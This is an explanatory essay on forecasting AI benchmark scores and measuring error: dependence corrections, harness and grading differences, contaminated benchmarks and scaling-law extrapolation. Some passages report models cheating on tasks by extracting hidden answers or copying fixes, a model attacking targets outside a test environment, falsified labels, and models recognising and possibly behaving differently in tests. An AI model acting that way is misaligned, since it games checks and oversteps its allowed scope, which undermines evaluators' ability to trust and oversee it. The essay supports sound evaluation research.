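Questions can be strongly correlated within groups without sharing a source. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu grouped questions by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40. The correlation arose only because the tests had different mixes of easy and hard problems. When every test had the same mix, simple 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. A developer who sees such a correlation should check whether the mix of tasks changed before attributing it to dependence.

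### Correcting the standard error

An analyst can estimate the effect of grouping from the test results themselves by calculating a clustered standard error. The analyst subtracts the average score from each result and adds up these deviations within each group. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared group totals, divided by the number of results. Suppose a model answers 10, 9, 5 and 4 questions correctly on four passages of 10 questions each, for an average of 70%. The group totals are 3, 2, −2 and −3, and their squares add up to 26. The standard error is therefore √26 / 40, or 12.7 percentage points, compared with 7.2 if the analyst had assumed independence.

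The method allows any pattern of correlation within groups, but it requires many independent groups. With four equal groups, it underestimates the variance by a quarter on average, because it measures deviations from the test's mean score instead of the true mean. With one group, the deviations cancel and the standard error is zero, however uncertain the score is.

Resampling whole groups has the same weakness. The analyst randomly draws as many passages as the test contains, allowing repeats, and computes the score on all the questions for each passage drawn. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Qiu checked how often such intervals contained the true score on GSM-Symbolic.

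| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Simple 95% interval correct | Resampled 95% interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the resampled intervals were correct 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because resampling a single repository always gives the same set of tasks.

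Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and widens the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated tests, this brought the share of correct intervals to 93–98% for GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% for SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository. The method suits forecasting because a developer can fix the correlation in advance, along with the forecast, and can't adjust it later to excuse a miss.

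The borrowed correlation has to suit the new model, though, and correlations vary between systems. Among the 129 systems with usable SWE-bench results, the middle 90% of correlations ran from 0.007 to 0.073. The method also failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time with 10 templates.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

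If a developer forecasts that a new model will beat the old one by 5 points, both models should answer the same questions. The analyst subtracts the old model's score from the new model's on each question and computes the standard error of the mean difference. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out.

Wang gives figures for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the models answer different questions, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If they answer the same questions, a difference of 8 points is enough, and averaging many answers to each question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

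Miller bases his advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions on a similar calculation, but he makes an arithmetic error. He says that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance by a third, when his formula gives a half. Detecting a 3-point difference in his example would therefore take about 727 questions, not 969.

Pairing also cancels some of a grader's errors if the grader is equally lenient towards both models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons for a similar reason, and the software it describes does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items.

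Differences within a group can still be dependent after pairing. If the new model is better only at passages about sport, its gains will be concentrated in the questions on those passages. Miller therefore applies the clustered calculation to the differences, and Wang acknowledges leaving this step out. Pairing also can't help with a forecast of 70% for one model, since there is no second set of answers to subtract.

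### Modelling the variation between groups

A hierarchical model gives each group its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution. The beta-binomial model is the simplest version for right-or-wrong results. It draws each group's rate from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and then draws that group's results independently at that rate. The average rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation within a group is

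ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

For the reading test, a = 1.63 and b = 0.70 give an average of 70% and a correlation of 0.3. The counts are overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than the binomial variance. It equals the binomial variance times exactly the design effect. An analyst can use the model to compute the probability of an outcome, even for small counts, where the normal curve is unreliable.

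*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared this approach with others on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using the normal curve for averages of many independent results. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When questions were grouped, intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true value less often than intended, and only the hierarchical model reached the intended rate at every sample size.

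That comparison favoured the hierarchical model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model they fitted. They also tried data that didn't match the model's starting assumptions, and it generally did no worse than the normal curve. Real groups could be harder to model, for instance if nearly all users never see a bad response and a handful seek out hundreds. Their method fits a beta distribution to the groups, and with only a few groups it could easily miss that handful. The result would also depend heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

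Hierarchical models also pull the estimates for small groups towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as an advantage when some tasks have far fewer questions than others, because raw scores on the smaller tasks are erratic. But this can be harmful in a safety test. If a model refuses most dangerous requests but complies with all five about one weapon, its estimated compliance rate for that weapon will be lower than the observed 100%, making the model look safer than it was in the test.

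Trials can be grouped by prompt wording as well as by topic or user. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats each wording as a group to estimate how much a system's performance depends on wording when there is little data. A developer who tested only one wording has only one group, and can't tell from that test how much another wording would have changed the score.

### Exchangeability, a weaker assumption

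Results are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent trials with the same success rate are exchangeable, but exchangeable trials can be dependent. For example, the results on ten questions about a passage of unknown difficulty are exchangeable if nothing distinguishes one question from another, but a correct answer to one raises the chance of a correct answer to the next because it suggests that the passage is easy.

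The 500 results on the reading test are not exchangeable, because swapping results between passages would break up the bunches of related results. The 50 passages may still be exchangeable as blocks. If so, a permutation test can check whether a model did worse after release than before. The analyst pools the passages from both periods, randomly relabels whole passages as "before" or "after" many times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling single questions instead would make the real gap look more surprising than it is.

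Ranking a new forecast error against earlier ones also requires only exchangeability. Suppose a developer has made 20 forecasts. If the sizes of the 20 errors are exchangeable, the newest has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, even if the errors are correlated because the forecasts came from the same flawed simulator. The assumption fails if something sets the newest forecast apart, for example if it is about a model with tools that earlier models lacked.

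Binomial tail probabilities and ordinary standard errors require independence as well. So does computing a Bayes factor from the previous section's negative log-likelihood, because this multiplies the probabilities of separate responses. If each bad response appears ten times, the analyst counts the same evidence ten times, and odds of 2 to 1 become about 1,000 to 1.

### Why 20 behaviours are fewer than 20 tests

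Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to compare their forecasts with a baseline. The test reverses the signs of the score differences on the 20 behaviours in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as favourable as the real one. It assumes that every pattern of signs is equally likely if neither method is better, which exchangeability doesn't guarantee. If one common cause pushes all 20 differences up or down together, they are exchangeable, but patterns with mostly matching signs are far more likely than mixed ones.

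Suppose one method wins on all 20 behaviours. Under the sign-flip test, the chance of that is 1 in 1,048,576. But if the behaviours form four blocks of five that always move together, the true chance is 1 in 16, so even winning on all 20 would not meet the usual 1-in-20 threshold. Weaker correlations also make the results less informative. With a correlation of 0.2 between every two behaviours, the design effect is 4.8, and the average over 20 behaviours is about as informative as an average over four independent ones.

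The published errors give some reason to suspect that the trials are linked. Of the 11 behaviours that involve harmful content or vulnerable users, 8 were more common after release than forecast, 2 were less common and 1 matched to the published precision. If the 10 errors were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction, 8 or more would be underestimates about 5% of the time. In all eight cases the outcome was also above the previous model's rate, so whichever method had forecast the higher rate was closer. A general rise in misbehaviour, or a grader that had become stricter, could have decided all eight comparisons at once.

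Williams and colleagues attribute part of their results to a fixed bias in the simulation, and some errors did recur from one release to the next. The actual harassment rate was 1.82 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 1.92 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.74 times for GPT-5.4. These three misses are therefore weak evidence of three separate problems, but the pattern could help correct later forecasts. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two ratios would have given 68.3 per 100,000, within 8% of the actual 63.4. I chose harassment after seeing the results, so a fair test of this correction would need the next release.

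The team also reports a strong correlation between forecasts and outcomes over 60 pairs (20 behaviours in each of three releases). Pairs from the same release or the same behaviour have much in common, so there are fewer than 60 independent trials. A cautious analyst could combine the behaviours into one score per release and apply the sign-flip test to those scores. The developer would then need at least five releases, all in the method's favour, to get a p-value below 1 in 20.

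## When forecast and outcome are measured differently

Correcting for dependence gives an error bar the right width for one measurement procedure. If a developer forecasts a score under one procedure and someone else measures the outcome under another, the two numbers can differ by much more than the error bar allows, even if the forecast was perfect. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one procedure and 99.9% under another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A forecast of 80% would have been 17 points too high under the first procedure and 20 points too low under the second.

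### The software around the model

The gap comes mainly from the harness, the software that presents each task to a model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models, and it keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

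| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Changing the harness alone added 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Across effort settings, scores varied by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter. Omitting the effort setting would therefore make a forecast almost useless for the Standard harness but matter little for the Provider Adapter. Guessing a missing setting is also risky, since Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none.

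OpenAI had already investigated the harness because its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding.

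ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's own tools. OpenAI uses the two memory settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so Provider Adapter results are better for checking a forecast about those products. They may be a poor guide for customers who build on the same model with other settings.

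Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage did too. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

A few words in a test's instructions can affect the result as much as the software does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

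### What counts as a success

Two people can also disagree about how to score the same set of runs. METR (2026), which tests how well AI models work on their own, tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

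METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. If OpenAI had forecast 40 hours, its forecast for the same runs would have been 3.5 times too high under the first method, 1.8 times too low under the second, and at least 6.7 times too low under the third.

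Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have changed all three numbers.

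Scoring rules can even reverse the direction of a change. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the score for the average length in characters:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5, an older model, had a raw score of 58.4, and its answers averaged 2,313 characters. Sol had a raw score of 55.6, and its answers averaged 1,764 characters. The adjustment lowers GPT-5.5's score by 1.9 points to 56.5 and raises Sol's by 1.4 points to 57.0. A forecast that Sol would do better than GPT-5.5 is therefore wrong on raw scores but right on adjusted ones.

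A further complication in tests of dangerous abilities is that a model may refuse a task it could have done. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, and argues that the few large jumps in Astra's results on biology tests are probably artefacts of this rule. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and completes half of the other 80, and so scores 60%. A new model that refuses 40 tasks and completes half of the other 60 scores 70%. The new model appears more capable than forecast only because it refuses more often.

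### Faulty, leaked and replaced questions

Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the answer key. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics it maintains. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

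If the answer key is wrong on a third of the problems, a model that can solve 60% of the problems scores only 40%. A developer who forecast 60% would seem to have overestimated the model by 20 points until Epoch corrected the key. Such errors have less effect on forecasts of which model will do better. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects posts by Epoch and others, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

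FrontierMath had already produced one well-known discrepancy. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, but Epoch measured about 10% in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had submitted a pre-release version of the model and that the problem set had changed in between. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch evaluator reported a score of 11% for the smaller o3-mini and suggested that extra computing power, tools or majority voting might explain OpenAI's higher figures. Under the limits Epoch now publishes, a model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and it gets no marks if it reaches 1,000,000 without answering.

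SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had faulty tests and leaked questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks or solutions in training. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%).

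That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model had trouble with. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a model with no prior knowledge of the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, so a score can match its forecast because the two errors cancel out.

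OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. Some tests, for example, accept only the exact class names that the original programmers used. The highest score a model could earn by solving tasks properly is therefore about 70% to 85%, depending on which estimate is right.

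Some models found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit in which the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the change histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

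If the 63% share held across the benchmark, Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but closing off retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. It could evidently complete most of those tasks another way, possibly by remembering the fixes from training. Its score without retrieval, 73.0%, is still above the 70% ceiling that OpenAI's estimate implies, so either it had memorised some answers or some of the "broken" tasks are passable.

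Whether retrieval should count depends on the forecast. A programmer may be glad to have a fix the agent found online, but nobody has published fixes for bugs in private or brand-new software. A developer who used the 87.1% to forecast success on such work would probably overestimate it.

### Changed graders and missing safeguards

If the grader stays the same, its missed cases cancel when the developer compares two rates, but its false alarms don't. The measured rate is

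measured rate = true rate × share of bad responses caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless responses wrongly flagged

Suppose that 10 in 100,000 responses are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. It flags about 19 responses per 100,000, more than half of them harmless. If the developer switches to a grader that wrongly flags 3 in 10,000, the measured rate roughly doubles to 39, even though the model hasn't changed. Keeping the old grader avoids that error but understates real changes. If the true rate doubles to 20, the measured rate rises only 47%, from 19 to 28.

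OpenAI's graders have changed since GPT-5's original system card, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's rates for their comparison of Challenging Prompts results. OpenAI also went from tracking 6 kinds of misbehaviour in its employees' coding sessions to tracking 11, which could raise the total number of flags even if the model stayed the same. To allow for this, OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 past tasks with the same monitor. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

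Developers also often test a model without the safeguards that users get, and a correction for this difference that works for one model may not work for the next. In simulated office work that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, 18.8% of the time. The rate fell to 8.0% with a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user first. Users get this policy by default. Astra's rates were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. A developer who assumed that the policy would reduce Astra's rate by the same factor as Sol's would have forecast 1.4%, less than half the actual rate.

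### When the model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in production, even when the test uses the same harness, grader and safeguards as production.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They asked separate runs of the same model whether each complete transcript came from a test or from real use. They used other monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

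| Source of the transcripts | Detector's answer was "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
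| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector easily distinguished traditional tests from ordinary use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It could barely distinguish replayed conversations from production traffic.

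These results don't show that GPT-5.2 noticed the tests during them. The detector was asked directly whether each transcript came from a test, and it could read the whole transcript. It identified at least 99.6% of the transcripts in each of the 15 scheming datasets. In eight of those datasets, the monitor found no mention of a test in GPT-5.2's own reasoning. Nearly all the mentions it did find came from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 may also have noticed tests without mentioning them, so the true rate of awareness could be anywhere between the two measures.

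The figures are even weaker evidence about whether awareness changed what the model did. Monitors judged that thoughts about oversight affected decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but they based this on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause. To find the cause, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without the signs of a test and compare the model's behaviour. A low detection rate also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The replay method had a low detection rate, but its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

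A model that thinks it is being tested might behave well because it expects to be graded, or recklessly because it believes nothing in the test is real. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and does not yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the tests are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assigned task.

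Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Astra's good behaviour hard to interpret. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at max effort. Apollo also had only three days for testing. For both reasons, it believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment.

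Unspoken test awareness matters most, as a simple calculation shows. If Astra recognised the test in half of the labelling runs and never falsified anything in those, the 17 cases came from the other 5,000 runs. That is a rate of 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Awareness could hide a much higher rate only if Astra recognised nearly every test and usually didn't mention it. Apollo's statement was only about low rates of misbehaviour, though Transformer, a publication that covers AI, described the conclusion as making Apollo's tests "somewhat useless".

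### Separating the model from the measurement

A developer can avoid many of these problems by preparing for them when it makes the forecast:

1. Freeze the procedure. Save the harness, effort setting, tools, prompts, questions, answer key, grader and scoring rule, and record their versions alongside the forecast.
2. If any of these has changed by the time the outcome is measured, run the old model under the new procedure as well.
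3. Score the new model under both procedures.
4. Report both results, and any others from equally defensible procedures, as a range.

Running the old model again splits the apparent change into two parts:

model effect = new model's score − old model's score, both under the new procedure

measurement effect = old model's score under the new procedure − its score under the old one

The widely reported scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol differ by 92.1 points. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the measurement requires Sol's score on the same games with the new memory features. OpenAI's experiment used the public games instead, where the features added 25 points to Sol's score, multiplying it by 2.9. If the features added 25 points on the other games too, the measurement effect would be 25 points and the model effect 67. If they multiplied the score by 2.9, the measurement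 effect would be 15 points and the model effect 77. With both models in the Standard harness, the difference is 55 points. Astra's advantage over Sol is therefore roughly 55 to 77 points, depending on the harness and on how the features would affect Sol's score on the other games, which one more run of Sol could measure.

If only the grader or the scoring rule has changed, the developer can easily check the effect by regrading saved responses, much as METR got three time horizons from one set of runs. A new harness, prompt or effort setting requires new runs, because the model would have acted differently. If some questions have been corrected, the developer can compare results on the unchanged ones. FrontierMath has 203 unchanged problems, though they may be easier or harder than the rest.

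The developer can also run the released model in the pre-release set-up. Williams and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own production traffic. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come mainly from the replay. They found that the replay environment caused most of their largest errors. If the environment had been perfect, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

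Rerunning the old model doesn't solve contamination, because the new model may have been trained on questions that the old one wasn't. The developer should test both models on new questions, written after training ends and kept private. Test awareness is harder to remove. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks on which neither model had shown awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but this check can't detect unexpressed awareness.

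If a forecast falls outside the whole range of results, it missed under every procedure. For Sol's time horizon, a forecast of 4 hours would have been too low however METR treated cheating. If a forecast falls inside the range, as 40 hours would, the verdict should follow the procedure the developer registered in advance, and the range should be published beside it. Under METR's usual rule, a forecast of 40 hours would have been too high, but the range would show readers that this verdict depends on how METR scored the cheating.

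## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models and past trends

A developer can forecast a model's benchmark score before the model exists by extrapolating from smaller models trained in the same way. Outsiders rarely have such models, so they extrapolate from published scores. Researchers have compared both kinds of forecast with actual scores and found errors ranging from less than a point to 88 points. The largest errors occur when the smaller models can barely do the task.

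### From small models to a score

The forecast relies on two quantities. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It is roughly 6 × the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) × the tokens of training text. Loss, L, is the average NLL that the model gives to text it hasn't seen. The usual procedure has five steps:

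1. Train a "ladder" of small models on the same mix of data as the planned model.
2. Fit a curve that relates their loss to their compute.
3. Fit a second curve that relates their accuracy on the benchmark to their loss.
4. Put the planned model's compute into the first curve, and the resulting loss into the second.
5. Attach an interval.

Common choices for the two curves are

L = E + A × C^(−β)

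accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k × (L − M)))

E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, g is the score from guessing, M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between g and a perfect score, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the first curve with E + A / N^α + B / D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A small model trained on a lot of text can use the same compute as a large one trained on little, so compute alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

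Suppose a developer has three small models, with 0.01, 0.1 and 1 units of compute, and plans a model with 1,000 units. The benchmark offers four answers to each question. Two loss curves fit the small models almost equally well:

L = 0.6 + 0.4 × C^(−0.1)

L = 0.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.083)

They never differ by more than 0.2% on the small models, but at 1,000 units they give losses of 0.800 and 0.782, which differ by 2.3%. The accuracy curve is uncertain too. With k = 15 and M = 0.80, the small models should score 25.1%, 25.8% and 28.6%. With k = 13 and M = 0.77, those scores change by at most 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. The four combinations give very different forecasts for the large model:

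| | k = 15, M = 0.80 | k = 13, M = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6 | 62% | 55% |
| E = 0.5 | 68% | 60% |

The small models' scores can't show which forecast is right, so the interval should run at least from 55% to 68%. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, the standard error from sampling is only about 1.5 points, so an interval based on sampling alone would be far too narrow. The developer can judge the width better by leaving out the largest of the small models, forecasting their scores from the rest and measuring the errors, though this check usually extrapolates less far than the real forecast. An online demonstration, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, lets readers remove the largest runs from a fit and watch its predictions get worse.

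### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts for GPT-4. In the first, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

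The other forecast was of programming ability on HumanEval, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that solve it. OpenAI fitted the curve

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

This average gives a lot of weight to problems that the model rarely solves. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average pass rate as a model that solves both half the time. But the quantity in the formula, calculated with natural logarithms, is 1.20 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Forecasting this quantity accurately is therefore not the same as forecasting the headline score, which was 67.0%.

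OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups based on how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished. The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out very hard problems was practical because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, but a sudden new ability would be most surprising on those problems.

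Extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong forecast for GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model must say whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds and payoffs. The examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost. The model then gets a bet whose result doesn't match its expected value, such as a good bet that lost. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they learned to judge bets by the result, but GPT-4 did well.

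Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its graphs showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The loss forecast also depended on private code. Outsiders could run HumanEval on the released model but couldn't refit the curve or confirm how far OpenAI had extended it.

*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reviews a forecast made by someone outside OpenAI. The forecaster estimated GPT-4's compute and loss, and assumed that benchmark scores rise linearly as loss falls and that algorithms would not advance significantly. This gave a forecast of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 7 points higher. The forecast was still closer than the previous record of 75.2%, which was 11 points below GPT-4's score. Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders could not tell whether the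 error came from an advance in algorithms or a wrong estimate of compute.

Open projects have since made loss forecasts easier to check. Marin's *About Delphi* describes Delphi, a public series of increasingly large models with up to 25 billion parameters. The team preregistered a forecast of the largest model's final loss, made with 300 times less compute than the final run, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced that a later model with 129 billion parameters had reached a loss lower than the preregistered 2.252.

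In the worked example, a 0.2% error in the loss would change the accuracy forecast by only about half a percentage point if the accuracy curve were known exactly. Predicting accuracy from loss is usually harder than predicting the loss itself.

### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

On a multiple-choice question, a model's accuracy depends on the probability it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong answer 0.5%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the choices. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer but, unlike the small model, picks the wrong one.

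In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect with five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between a model's training compute and its score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer's probability only with those of the other choices, the share fell to 40%. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the share further.

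The choice of metric also affects whether an ability seems to emerge, meaning that it is absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. If successive models get each step right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, they complete the task 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time. The improvement looks more sudden when measured by completed tasks than by correct steps.

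A smoother metric can therefore make forecasting easier, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from earlier work that it removes only some of the irregularity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation with compute, because it also depends on the wrong answers. If a user needs the whole task done, the forecaster still has to convert the smooth metric into a forecast of completed tasks.

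### How well the forecasts did on held-out models

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-curve method on two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to 16 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which together used less than 1% of the compute of the two larger models. Across eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the tasks, including MMLU, both forecasts were within 2 points. When the team predicted accuracy directly from model and data size, without predicting the loss first, the average error was over 30 points.

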